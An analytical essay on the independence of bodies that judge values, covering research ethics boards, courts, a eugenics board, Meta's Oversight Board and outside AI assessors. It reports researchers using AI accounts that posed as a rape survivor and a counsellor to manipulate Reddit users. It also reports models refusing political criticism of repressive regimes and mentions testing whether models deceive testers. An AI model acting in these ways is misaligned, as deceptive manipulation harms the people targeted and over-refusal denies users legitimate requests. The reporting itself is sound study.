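In 2008, GAO investigators began creating a fictitious medical device company and forged a medical licence for its researcher. They wrote a plan for testing the company's made-up product, which was meant to help women heal after surgery, and sent it to three independent boards. Kutz (2009) reported the results to Congress in *Human Subjects Research*.

The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices. One board approved the study unanimously after minor edits, and its minutes called the plan "probably very safe". The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the device for sale, and the board did not check the agency's public database. The other two boards raised so many problems that the investigators gave up. One asked for the results of animal tests that the protocol mentioned, and an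 employee later called the protocol "junk". A member of the other board called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* identifies the board that approved the study as Coast IRB, of Colorado Springs, which announced its closure within weeks of the hearing.

GAO's test is better evidence of weak checking than of capture, and it does not show that commercial boards sell approvals. All three boards were independent and worked for clients, yet two of them turned this client away. GAO tested no university board for comparison. It chose these three because their initial paperwork was lighter than other boards', which probably made a careless board easier to find. One approval in three attempts is compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 percent.

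Evaluator shopping could work, because a sponsor with a bad plan needs only one board to approve it. The FDA considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews of the same study, but dropped the idea in 2006 after concluding that shopping was not enough of a problem to justify a rule.

The investigators also set up their own board, although none of them had medical expertise. They registered it with the health department and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company then asked it to approve a new clinic for a trial involving invasive surgery. The trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated product, so the fake board could have approved the clinic without registering with anyone. The department also accepted the fake board as the reviewer for the fake device company, which could then have applied for federal research money. Officials told GAO that they did not check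 whether the information in such applications was true.

### Private equity and the companies that review drug trials

Independent boards' share of investigational drug research nearly doubled between 2012 and 2021. In 2021 it reached 48 percent, passing the universities' share, which was 42 percent, for the first time. FDA officials cautioned that the pandemic had shut down much university research that year. Only about 2 percent of American boards are independent, so on average each reviews a great deal of research. According to GAO, two companies, WCG and Advarra, handled about 92 percent of the independent boards' share, which works out to about 44 percent of all the drug research in the data. Both companies grew by buying smaller boards with money from private equity firms, which buy businesses, try to make them more valuable and sell them.

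Sponsors like independent boards mainly because they are quick. Four independent boards told GAO that they typically began reviewing a study within about a week, while three boards attached to institutions took three to eight weeks. Quick reviews are not necessarily lenient, since independent boards can pay their members and meet several times a week, whereas university boards rely largely on unpaid professors with other work to do. Some people GAO interviewed credited private equity with better training and more staff, but most of the experts worried that investors' emphasis on speed and profit might lead boards to give less attention to possible harm.

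The most detailed investigation is The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, published in 2025. In late 2019 Novo Holdings, the parent of the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk, invested in WCG, and two Novo Holdings officials later joined WCG's corporate board. Novo Nordisk chose WCG to review 17 trials between 2012 and the investment, and at least 46 in the six years after it. Most of the later trials concerned new uses for semaglutide, the main ingredient in Novo Nordisk's diabetes drug Ozempic.

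The rate therefore rose from about two trials a year to nearly eight. Some increase was likely anyway, because Novo Nordisk was testing semaglutide against more diseases and WCG was buying rival boards. The published figures leave out the trials that Novo Nordisk sent elsewhere, so they don't show whether WCG's share grew. Even if the investment brought WCG more work, it would have influenced the choice of reviewer but not necessarily the reviews, which are confidential.

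WCG would not discuss its clients' trials with The New York Times. In a 2021 filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, it denied having a conflict of interest and said that its commercial interests were separate from its ethics reviews, but warned that regulators might disagree because it also sells services to the companies whose trials it reviews. It now earns more from helping drug companies design trials and find volunteers than from ethics review. Refusing to approve a trial could therefore endanger contracts worth more than the review fee, whoever owns the company. Novo Nordisk said that it expected its partners to meet strict ethical standards.

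Advarra's ties are less direct. In 2018, the private equity firm Blackstone bought Clarus, which funds drug trials. In 2022, Blackstone and another fund took a majority stake in Advarra, which has reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in the Clarus portfolio. Blackstone said it did not make operational decisions for those drug companies, and Advarra said Blackstone had never tried to influence a review. Advarra also said it recommends changes to the vast majority of protocols, though many of these may be minor.

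Three former Advarra employees described quotas for processing consent forms, and one said staff could earn a bonus for exceeding a certain number. Advarra denied both claims. If the employees are right, the company pressed staff to work faster, which is different from pressing them to approve more, although a hurried editor will probably miss more problems.

Advarra approved a drug trial in which genetic tests showed that 274 volunteers were especially likely to suffer brain injuries from the drug. Under the protocol, the researchers did not tell them. Two of these volunteers died, and more than 100 others had bleeding or swelling in the brain. Advarra replied that ethics panels outside the United States had approved the same protocol. That is a fair answer to the charge that private equity caused the approval, but it does not address whether the approval was wrong.

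The best evidence that ownership changed how a board worked comes from John Ennever, a former vice-president of Western, the oldest independent board. He told The New York Times that when a private equity firm bought Western in 2012, it laid off 30 percent of the workforce and replaced outside board members with employees. An employee who votes against a client's study has more to lose than an outside doctor who attends for a fee. But this is one former executive's account, the buyer declined to comment, and nobody has compared Western's decisions before and after the sale.

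### Few inspections, and what they look for

A board's conflict of interest would matter less if federal inspectors visited often and examined the quality of its decisions. According to GAO, the FDA carried out about 133 inspections a year from 2010 to 2021 and reached roughly 13 percent of the organisations that run boards. OHRP averaged about seven a year, covering less than 1 percent of the boards it oversees. OHRP had been unsure of its authority over independent boards, so it did not complete its first routine inspection of one until 2022, when it found violations.

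FDA inspectors concluded that official action was needed in 4 percent of all inspections and 7 percent of inspections of independent boards. This is weak evidence against independent boards. If one inspection in 20 was of an independent board, 7 percent would mean about six adverse findings, instead of the three or four expected at the overall rate. In their formal letters, inspectors most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, violations that a captured board could avoid by keeping its paperwork in order.

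The FDA later reviewed its inspection choices and found that independent boards handled about half of the research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it selected for inspection, according to GAO's page tracking responses to its recommendations. Inspecting every board once every five years would take more than 300 visits a year, three times the current number. The FDA instead plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years, with no fixed schedule for the others. OHRP told GAO in December 2025 that staff cuts had slowed its own reforms. GAO has marked its recommendation on measuring boards' effectiveness as implemented because the regulators consulted experts, though they adopted no new measure.

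### The reply that universities have conflicts too

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argues that independent boards may have fewer conflicts of interest than university boards. A university employs the researchers its board reviews and depends on their grants, and board members may have to refuse a powerful colleague. An independent board doesn't answer to the university's leaders, and it may review hundreds of trials of a kind that a university board sees once a year.

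IFP's main example is Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old who died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999. James Wilson, who led the research, had a financial interest in a company that stood to gain from the trial. The university had waived parts of its conflict-of-interest policy and licensed technology exclusively to the company, which also paid for much of its research. The committees overseeing the work consisted largely of university staff.

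These ties are at least as troubling as Novo Holdings' stake in WCG, but the same doubt applies to them. They gave the university reasons to favour the trial, but they do not show that its board would have refused the trial without them. IFP is right that there is no evidence that university boards are ethically superior, but there is also none that they are inferior, because nobody has a measure of good review to apply to both kinds of board.

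A university's interests can also make its board too strict. IFP describes a study of a rare disease that used only stored tissue samples but took two and a half years to be approved, mostly because of paperwork problems. An independent board that saw an anonymised description estimated that the review would have taken about seven days and cost $1,105. Refusing or delaying a harmless study protects a university from its regulators but does nothing for research subjects, and it delays any benefit to patients.

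IFP would let federally funded researchers choose any properly constituted board and require their universities to accept the choice. To the worry that standards would fall, it responds that a board that failed a federal audit could lose its business, but audits are so rare that this is a weak threat. Researchers can compare boards on price and speed but not on how well they protect people, so boards would compete on price and speed. IFP also proposes more spot checks and compulsory accreditation, and its plan depends heavily on them.

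### Reform proposals in 2026

The federal government's current plans mainly aim to speed up trials. *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the federal health department (HHS), promises "significant IRB reform" and says board approval and contract negotiations can delay a trial by up to 13 months. Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) lists a rule requiring a single board of record as one possible measure. According to BioCentury's *Tracking FDA's TrialBlazer reforms* (2026), the rule would apply to industry trials at several sites and need formal rulemaking, which can take more than a year.

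DIA Global Forum's *The FDA sIRB Power Shift and Its Impact on Clinical Research Efficiency*, which discusses the FDA's earlier proposal for a similar rule, predicts that sponsors will have the final say over which board reviews a trial. A hospital that distrusted the sponsor's choice could no longer insist on review by its own board.

Other proposals address the conflicts directly. The FDA is planning a pilot in which outside institutions would both help companies write their applications for first tests in humans and review those applications. Hwang (2026), in *Advancing Innovation in Early-Stage Clinical Trials*, urged Congress to require a firewall between the staff who write protocols, the ethics committees and the reviewers, limits on how far an institution could depend on review fees from a few sponsors, and periodic FDA checks of the protocols. The limits on fees would make it easier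 for an institution to refuse a client, because losing one client would not ruin it.

Arnold Ventures says that university and commercial boards both face pressure to let studies go ahead. It wants performance standards, more money for inspections, and a rule requiring boards to look at similar failed studies before approving a new one.

### Ethicists who work for the hospital

A hospital ethics consultant may have to tell the hospital that a patient's family is right and its doctors are wrong. Critics suspect that consultants whose salaries the hospital pays will avoid saying so. The suspicion matters most in Texas, where an ethics committee's agreement can allow a hospital to stop treatment against a family's wishes. The physician Robert Truog argued in *Tackling Medical Futility in Texas* (2007) that these committees are a poor substitute for a jury of the patient's peers, because most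 members work in the hospital and share its outlook.

Hospitals may also have a financial interest. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, generally pays a fixed amount per admission, based on the diagnosis, so a long stay in intensive care can cost the hospital more than it receives. Supporters of ethics consultation cite the shorter stays in Schneiderman's trial as a benefit to patients, but shorter stays can also save hospitals money. The reduction could therefore have come from good advice or from capture, though relatives did not feel coerced.

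The charge that consultants avoid contradicting their employers is plausible, but researchers describe it as untested. One way to test it would be to send the same written case to hospital-employed and outside consultants, varying whether continued treatment would lose the hospital money. If only the hospital-employed consultants changed their advice in response, employment would be the likely reason. Counting how often committees side with doctors would not settle the question, because doctors may bring only their strongest cases.

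### Courts that compete for cases

Some American judges have competed for cases, even though litigants don't pay them and their salaries don't depend on how many cases they hear. In *Courting Failure* (2005), the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki argued that competition for large bankruptcies was corrupting the courts that handle them. A large company can often choose its court, since it may file where it is incorporated, where it has its headquarters or where a subsidiary has already filed. By 1996, nearly nine in ten large public companies that went bankrupt were choosing Delaware.

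LoPucki argued that courts elsewhere then tried to win cases back by approving higher fees for the lawyers and being more willing to leave failed managers in charge. Judges gained prestige and interesting work, and local lawyers made a great deal of money. As evidence of harm, LoPucki showed that companies reorganised in Delaware in the 1990s went bankrupt again much more often than those reorganised in most other courts.

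Companies chose to file in Delaware, however, so they may already have differed from those that filed elsewhere. Robert Rasmussen and Randall Thomas replied in *Whither the Race?* (2001) that a quick, cheap reorganisation may be worth having even if it fails more often. LoPucki's evidence that courts competed is stronger than the evidence that competition made their decisions worse.

Patent courts offer a clearer example because the person suing usually picks the court. In *Court Competition for Patent Cases* (2015), J. Jonas Anderson described how some federal trial courts attracted patent owners with quick trials and with rules that let them predict which judge would hear a case. The Eastern District of Texas, a largely rural area, received more than 40 percent of the country's patent suits in 2015. The Supreme Court tightened the rules on where patent owners can sue in 2017, and many cases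 moved.

Many patent cases went to Waco, also in Texas, where Alan Albright became the only federal judge in 2018. Anderson and Paul Gugliuzza report in *Federal Judge Seeks Patent Cases* (2021) that Waco received five patent cases in 2016 and 2017 combined and nearly 800 in 2020. Albright had openly encouraged patent lawyers to file there. Defendants often asked for a transfer to a more convenient court, and the appeals court that hears patent cases repeatedly ordered Albright to grant transfers he had refused. In 2022 the district's chief judge began assigning Waco's new patent cases at random among about a dozen judges.

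The Waco episode is closer to proof of capture than anything in the record on ethics boards. A judge sought cases from plaintiffs, and a higher court found that he had wrongly kept some of them. No money changed hands, but an evaluator that wants to be chosen has a reason to please whoever chooses it. The remedy in Waco was to stop plaintiffs from choosing the judge.

### Campaign money and seminars for judges

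Judges who must win elections have a more obvious conflict of interest. In 2002 a jury in West Virginia ordered the coal company A.T. Massey to pay $50 million to a smaller competitor. Before the appeal, Massey's chief executive spent $3 million supporting Brent Benjamin's successful campaign for the state's supreme court. Benjamin refused to step aside from the appeal and joined the 3–2 majority that overturned the award.

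In *Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that Benjamin should not have taken part because the spending created a serious risk of bias. The Court relied on that risk, without finding that he was actually biased, because a judge's motives are almost impossible to prove and judges may not know them. The same reasoning would justify barring an ethics board from reviewing its owner's trials, even without proof that it had reviewed them too leniently.

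*Ideas Have Consequences* (2022), by Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu, measured a change in federal judges' decisions after they attended economics courses funded by corporations and conservative foundations. The legal scholar Henry Manne ran the courses from 1976 to 1999. Nearly half of all federal judges attended the main course, which lasted about two weeks. The study used published appeals decisions and about a million criminal sentences.

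One study compared judges' decisions before and after an economics course with those of colleagues who had not attended. Because cases were randomly assigned, a change in the mix of cases was unlikely to explain any difference. After the course, judges used more economic language, ruled more conservatively in economic cases, decided against regulatory agencies more often and imposed longer prison sentences.

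Judges chose whether to attend, so those who did may already have been moving in that direction. Ash, Chen and Naidu found no trend before attendance that could explain the results. Their study is therefore good evidence that the course changed decisions, but such a change is not necessarily capture. The lecturers included eminent economists, and people who think judges had understood too little about the costs of regulation will see the course as education. The longer prison sentences were also of no obvious use to the corporate donors, which suggests that judges had absorbed a general way of thinking about incentives and deterrence and were not returning a favour. The donors still gained from many of the rulings without anyone having to ask a judge for anything.

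### Dismissing immigration judges

US asylum judges can lose their jobs if the government dislikes their decisions. The attorney general appoints them, can dismiss them and can overrule the appeals board above them. Since early 2025 the government has dismissed an unusually large number of judges, and NPR reported about 100 dismissals that year from a corps of roughly 700. Many of those dismissed were at or near the end of a two-year probation and received no explanation. The government also authorised military lawyers to serve as temporary immigration judges, and advertised for "deportation judges". The Justice Department has said that it must act against judges who show systematic bias toward either side.

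In 2002 Attorney General John Ashcroft announced plans to cut the immigration appeals board from 23 members to 11. Peter Levinson, a former congressional lawyer, later compared the members' records and found that those who lost their places had tended to rule for immigrants more often than those who stayed.

Dismissals can change a court's decisions by replacing some judges and frightening the others. Replacement can't fully explain the recent fall in asylum grants, because most judges who stayed also became stricter. Fear is one possible reason, and new rules that bound every judge are another. Researchers could try to separate the two by comparing judges still on probation with colleagues in the same court who have more job protection. Both groups apply the same law to similar cases, so a larger change among those on probation would suggest fear of dismissal mattered.

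The power to dismiss judges is a serious threat to their independence, even without such a study. An asylum applicant is in a dispute with the government, which can remove the judge. Some federal judges have life tenure mainly to protect them from this risk.

### North Carolina's eugenics board

In the cases above, someone outside the evaluating body wanted a particular result, but North Carolina created a board whose purpose was itself wrong. A 1929 law allowed the sterilisation of people whom officials considered mentally "defective". The state's supreme court struck it down in 1933 because it gave those people no notice or hearing. Within months, the legislature created the Eugenics Board of North Carolina, with procedures meant to provide both.

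North Carolina's sterilisation board had formal safeguards, but it approved about 90 percent of the petitions it received. Its five members included the state's attorney general, its commissioner of public welfare and senior public doctors. They considered written petitions to sterilise people for mental illness, epilepsy or "feeblemindedness". The person concerned could ask for a hearing, and the board's decisions could be appealed to the courts. The state sterilised about 7,600 people between 1929 and 1974.

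One of them was Elaine Riddick, a Black girl who became pregnant at 13 after a neighbour raped her. The board approved her sterilisation on the ground that she was feebleminded, and doctors carried it out when she gave birth in 1968. Her grandmother, who could not read, had marked the consent form with an X.

The board was not independent of the people who brought it cases. Public institutions and county welfare departments filed the petitions, and the state's commissioner of public welfare sat on the board. Members relied on what social workers and doctors wrote about a person, often including an intelligence test score. Some women sought sterilisation themselves when contraception was hard to obtain, as the historian Johanna Schoen found in *Choice and Coercion* (2005), but many of the other people named in petitions had little power to resist.

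More independence would probably have helped in some of these cases, since an outsider might have questioned a file with little evidence. It would not have been enough if the outsider shared the belief that the state should prevent people it considered unfit from having children. Many educated Americans held that belief in the 1930s. The US Supreme Court, whose justices have the protection of life tenure, had upheld a similar Virginia law by eight votes to one in *Buck v. Bell* (1927).

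The board would have scored well on consistency, because a second board with the same outlook would have agreed with it about nearly every petition. A board that included some opponents of eugenics would have been less consistent and done less harm. The board's records remained closed to the public for decades, until Schoen gained access and shared them with the *Winston-Salem Journal*, which published an investigation in 2002. The governor apologised that year. In 2013, nearly 40 years after the last operation, the legislature set aside $10 million for surviving victims.

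## Ethics boards and outside assessors at technology companies

Research ethics boards do not review most AI research. A laboratory that trains a model on existing data may have no human subjects, and under American rules, boards should not consider the long-range effects of a study's findings. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, used a language model to search the papers of two large AI conferences. Even among the papers that collected data from people, only about a quarter reported independent ethical review, though some of the others may have had a review without reporting it. Since about 2018, universities and companies have set up their own bodies to review AI work that research ethics boards do not cover. Some of these bodies control funding or products, while others can only advise.

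### Stanford's review before funding

Stanford University created its Ethics and Society Review (ESR) in 2020, modeled on its research ethics board, as The Stanford Daily recounts. The ESR asks about harm to society rather than to research subjects. Its power comes from an agreement with a Stanford institute that funds AI research, which Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe in *ESR*. Applicants add a short statement to their grant proposal that lists the risks to society and what they will do about them. The institute picks the proposals it wants to fund, then at least two professors from different fields read each one, score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. If the panel is worried, the applicants must respond, sometimes more than once. The institute holds the money until the process ends. The panel may recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final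 decision.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, asked 16 teams to respond and eventually supported all 41. The discussions may have fixed the problems, or the professors may have been reluctant to refuse their colleagues. One team wanted to build sensors that detect stress at work, which an employer could use to watch its staff. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once somebody sold the technology. The panel settled for a promise to explain the privacy features in every paper from the project. That promise is easy to keep and would not stop an employer from misusing the product.

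Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58 percent said the review had influenced the design of their project. The respondents came from 23 of the 35 smaller projects. If the review influenced none of the other 12, the share falls to about 38 percent. In interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name something they had changed, although one of the four had rethought the project's main research question. Six more expected the review to shape their work later. Bernstein and colleagues point out that they had no record of the researchers' earlier habits, and that some had applied to the programme because it included the review. Researchers who may want another grant from the same institute also have a reason to speak well of the review, and the changes they made did not necessarily make their projects safer.

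The documents are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's memory or politeness. For 26 of the 35 smaller projects, panellists raised a risk that the applicants had not mentioned. It is unknown whether a second panel would have raised the same risks. Bernstein and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.96, but this measures agreement between the two researchers who sorted the comments by theme, not agreement among the panellists about the projects. One medical researcher complained that the review had not helped with deciding "whether the positives outweigh the negatives", which is the central value judgment in the exercise.

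The ESR's main advantage is that it reviews research before it starts. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began in 2020 to ask for a statement of broader impact with each paper, when the research was already finished. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers that year, rejected four, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. A conference can refuse to publish a paper, but it can't change how a team collected its data. The organisers also referred only papers with strong technical reviews, so 13 is a poor guide to how many submissions had ethical problems.

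### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to post more than 1,700 comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The users did not know, and the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor or a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model guessed the user's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts so that the first could tailor its argument.

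A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It warned that the study would be exceptionally difficult, and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and obey the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following the last two recommendations. According to the forum's moderators, the researchers also switched to personalised arguments without going back to the committee.

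The moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers then decided not to publish. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance.

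The committee had identified the features that later caused the outrage, but it had no binding veto. A veto might have stopped the study, though members may hesitate to give an opinion that they know will end a colleague's project. Nor would a veto have caught the later switch to personalised arguments unless somebody was checking. Outsiders with a public platform and lawyers eventually stopped publication.

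### Google's council and Axon's board

Google announced an outside council on AI ethics on 26 March 2019. Its eight members were to meet four times that year and could only advise. One was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, before it had given any opinions.

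The dispute was over who was fit to judge, and no procedure for reaching verdicts would have settled it. Google's critics thought a person with James's views should have no say over technology that affects the people she opposed. Her defenders could reply that a council without conservatives would represent only part of the public. A company that wants its board to reflect disagreement about values will probably face the same objection from one side or the other.

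Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, set up a board in 2018 that lasted longer and achieved more. In 2019 the board advised against putting facial recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In May 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive announced a far broader plan to put Taser drones in schools. Nine of the 12 board members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

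The resignations succeeded after the vote had failed, probably because they embarrassed the company publicly, but members who have resigned can't use that pressure again. Axon replaced the board with a new advisory council, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon body cameras with facial recognition. Axon had followed the 2019 advice for about six years but was free to abandon it at any time.

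### Boards that stay out of the news

Google's council and Axon's board are famous because they broke down in public. A board that quietly improves products or approves everything gets no press coverage, so we can't infer from the famous cases how often boards fail. They are more useful for identifying ways a board can fail, such as a dispute over membership or a chief executive who ignores a vote.

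*Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data in companies, government, universities and nonprofits. Eight described an internal board that reviewed algorithms. Four of these boards were in health care, two in finance, one in government and one at a technology company. Five of the eight could decide whether an algorithm went ahead, but the technology company's board could not. The boards in health care and finance may have been stronger because hospitals and banks already answer to regulators and are used to having someone inside who can refuse. A single board is weak evidence about the technology industry, however.

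None of the 17 interviewees could give a clear standard of success. Some organisations counted reviews or approvals, and one in finance took the absence of public failures as a good sign. A board that approved everything could do well on both measures until something went wrong. Thirteen interviewees mentioned a conflict between responsible AI and profit, and three thought such work was vulnerable in an economic downturn.

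Hadley and colleagues sought out people likely to be involved in responsible AI, so their sample probably exaggerates how common such boards are. The interviewees were also describing their own employers. The study is good evidence that some organisations give internal boards a real veto, but it doesn't show whether the boards use it well.

### How Meta's Oversight Board works

Meta's Oversight Board is the closest thing to a court inside a technology company. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Board in 2018, when critics were attacking the company both for removing legitimate speech and for leaving dangerous posts up. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020. The Oversight Board (2026) describes itself as an independent body of 20 experts from around the world.

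Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about a post, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board chooses which cases to hear. It examines whether Meta followed its own rules, its stated values and its human rights commitments, and it publishes its reasons. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta unless obeying them could break the law, according to the Oversight Board (2024). The Board also recommends changes to Meta's rules, which Meta must respond to publicly within 60 days but may reject.

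In its most famous ruling, the Board acted much like a court. In May 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump after the attack on the US Capitol, but held that the company could not suspend anyone indefinitely when its rules provided for no such penalty. It declined to choose a penalty itself and gave Facebook six months to do so. Facebook chose a two-year suspension. The Board had addressed the narrower question of whether the company had followed its own rules, rather than how long a former president should be silenced.

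The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 558,235 appeals that year and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Thirty-one of the 65 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta reverses itself after learning that the Board has selected a case. The Board chooses its cases deliberately, so these reversals don't show how often Meta is wrong across its platforms, but they do suggest that many users with good complaints lose because the Board doesn't select their cases.

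The Board has also exposed serious mistakes by Meta's moderators. Three moderators reviewed a video of men in Nigeria who had been beaten for allegedly being gay, and left it up. The Board found that the video broke four rules and put the men at immediate risk by showing their faces. The Board's own consistency is harder to judge. It hears cases in small panels and could test its consistency by giving the same case to two of them, but it has published no such comparison.

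Meta funds the Oversight Board through a trust from which it cannot take money back. The annual report describes a $30 million contribution in 2024 that funded the Board through 2027. Reuters (2026) reports that the 2024 commitment was at least $30 million a year for three years, and that Meta has since extended the funding through 2028 by an undisclosed amount. The trust protects the Board from punishment for a particular ruling, but the Board still has to ask Meta for more money every few years.

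The Oversight Board also depends on Meta for information because, unlike a court, it can ask for documents but cannot order the company to produce them. In *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, a review of its first five years, the Board concedes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". A whistleblower revealed cross-check, a programme that gave extra reviews to posts by prominent users before Meta removed them. The Board then investigated and made 32 recommendations about it.

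### How far Meta complies

The Board tracks whether Meta follows its recommendations and asks for proof. In 2025 it reported that Meta had implemented, was working on, or said it already followed 74 percent of the 317 recommendations made since 2021. The detailed figures for August 2025, which cover 315 of the 317, are less favorable to Meta.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Published information demonstrates full implementation | 60 |
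| Published information demonstrates partial implementation | 47 |
| Meta reports progress | 89 |
| Meta reports that it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 |
| Meta declined, in some cases after studying feasibility | 46 |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 |

Outsiders can therefore confirm that about 19 percent of the recommendations were fully implemented, and about 34 percent at least partially. According to the five-year review, however, Meta "has implemented 75%" of them, a figure that counts work in progress as finished. In its own list for the second half of 2025, Meta classes 21 of 89 recommendations as complete and 49 as in progress.

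Compliance rates are a weak measure of influence because the Board could raise its rate by asking for easier changes. Its evidence about effects is more interesting. After Meta relaxed a near-automatic ban on the Arabic word "shaheed" (roughly "martyr") beside the names of people it considered dangerous, the Board counted a 19.5 percent rise in the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word. The comparison has no control group, and the news changed between the two periods, so the new rule may not explain the whole rise. The rise is also an improvement only if Meta had been wrong to remove such posts.

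Meta rewrote its rules on hateful speech in January 2025. According to The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025), the company dropped its restrictions on calling gay people mentally ill and on describing women as "household objects or property". The Board criticised the overhaul in April and made 17 recommendations. It can overturn Meta's decisions about posts, but it cannot strike down the company's rules, as a constitutional court could, and Meta may ignore its advice about them.

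A reported reform does not guarantee better conduct either. In June 2025 Meta told the Oversight Board that it had created a framework for protecting elections, as the Board had recommended. In October 2026 the Board's co-chairs issued a statement about Meta's handling of political accounts in the United States and Brazil (Oversight Board, 2026). IANS's *Oversight Board criticises Meta over election-related moderation errors* (2026) reports that Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of the "No Kings" protest movement and against advertising accounts linked to President Lula during his election campaign. The Board asked why Meta's cross-check programme had not covered the accounts, five years after the Board began investigating that programme.

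Opinions of the Oversight Board differ. Turner (2026), writing for Meta in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, calls it "an industry-leading model". Platformer, an outside publication, writes in *Oversight Board* that "few are satisfied with the result". The Board acknowledges that it hoped other platforms would adopt the model and that none has.

### The Board turns to AI

The Oversight Board first dealt with AI in its ordinary cases. In *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*, it ordered Meta to remove a deepfake of a local politician because the video contained hate speech against refugees. Meta began labelling AI-generated content in 2024 after another of the Board's rulings. In 2026 the Board called for independent oversight of Meta's plan to let more advanced AI models moderate content.

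In July 2026 the Board tested AI models from Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI and judged their conduct, although some of these companies had never agreed to its authority. *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta's Oversight Board says* (MLex, 2026) reports that the models refused requests for political criticism of repressive regimes more than twice as often as requests for political criticism of more democratic ones. The Board called this "censorship by proxy". Its verdict, which is not binding, rests on the value judgment that freedom of expression should count for more than a government's wish to avoid criticism, and on human rights standards that many states have accepted. *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* (Bell, 2026) describes the study as an attempt to extend the Board's influence beyond Meta.

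The Oversight Board followed it in October with an open letter to AI developers, *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The Board's members have an interest in calling for independent oversight, since they would be obvious candidates to run it. There is a stronger case for copying the Board's practice of publishing its reasons than for copying the rest of its model. As Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From the Oversight Board* argues, published decisions create precedents and let the public criticise them. The public would not know that the Board and Meta disagreed about the 2025 rules if the Board had given its advice in private.

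### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies have begun to let outside specialists work inside their laboratories. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

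In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study how AI models behave or work internally. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These assessors judge risk and conduct. They can investigate whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it deceived its testers. Their job is not to decide whose values a model should follow, or whether it was right to refuse a lawful but cruel request. An assessor who only estimates a risk leaves the company to judge whether it is acceptable, but one who calls the risk unacceptable is making a value judgment, as a research ethics board does.

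The right to publish gives the assessor an advantage over the Zurich committee and the boards in Hadley's interviews, whose opinions stayed private unless something went wrong. Its value will depend on the exceptions. A redaction that protects a trade secret may also hide the detail that made a finding alarming, and a delayed report may appear after the company has released the model. Readers could better judge the effect of these exceptions if each report stated how many passages the company removed and how long it asked the assessor to wait.

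Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners have legal authority to be there, and American regulators move the lead examiners between banks every few years so that they don't grow too close to the people they supervise. METR works at Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. An assessor that wants to be invited back has some of the same reasons to be cautious as a commercial research board that wants to review a sponsor's next trial. Both arrangements were weeks old at the beginning of December 2026, and what is known of their terms comes from the companies. The first serious disagreement over a redaction will reveal more about how the arrangements work than the terms do.

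## What carries over to a body that judges AI conduct

The record of ethics boards and courts supports an argument from precedent against the claim that nobody can check values. The argument is that societies already obtain usable verdicts on values, and that the conduct of AI systems raises the same kind of questions. If so, values can be evaluated, and anyone who prefers intent alignment needs another reason for it. Both premises are partly true, but they support a narrower conclusion than this.

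### The argument from precedent

The first premise, that societies obtain usable verdicts on values, is true. Scientists abandon studies that boards refuse, and governments usually obey courts that strike down their laws. But the verdict may depend on who gives it, as it did for the study of premature babies and for thousands of asylum applicants. Defenders of these institutions can reply that an imperfect verdict is often better than an endless dispute. That is a good reason to have courts, but a coin toss would also end a dispute, and a developer who wants an AI system to act on good values needs verdicts that are usually right as well as final.

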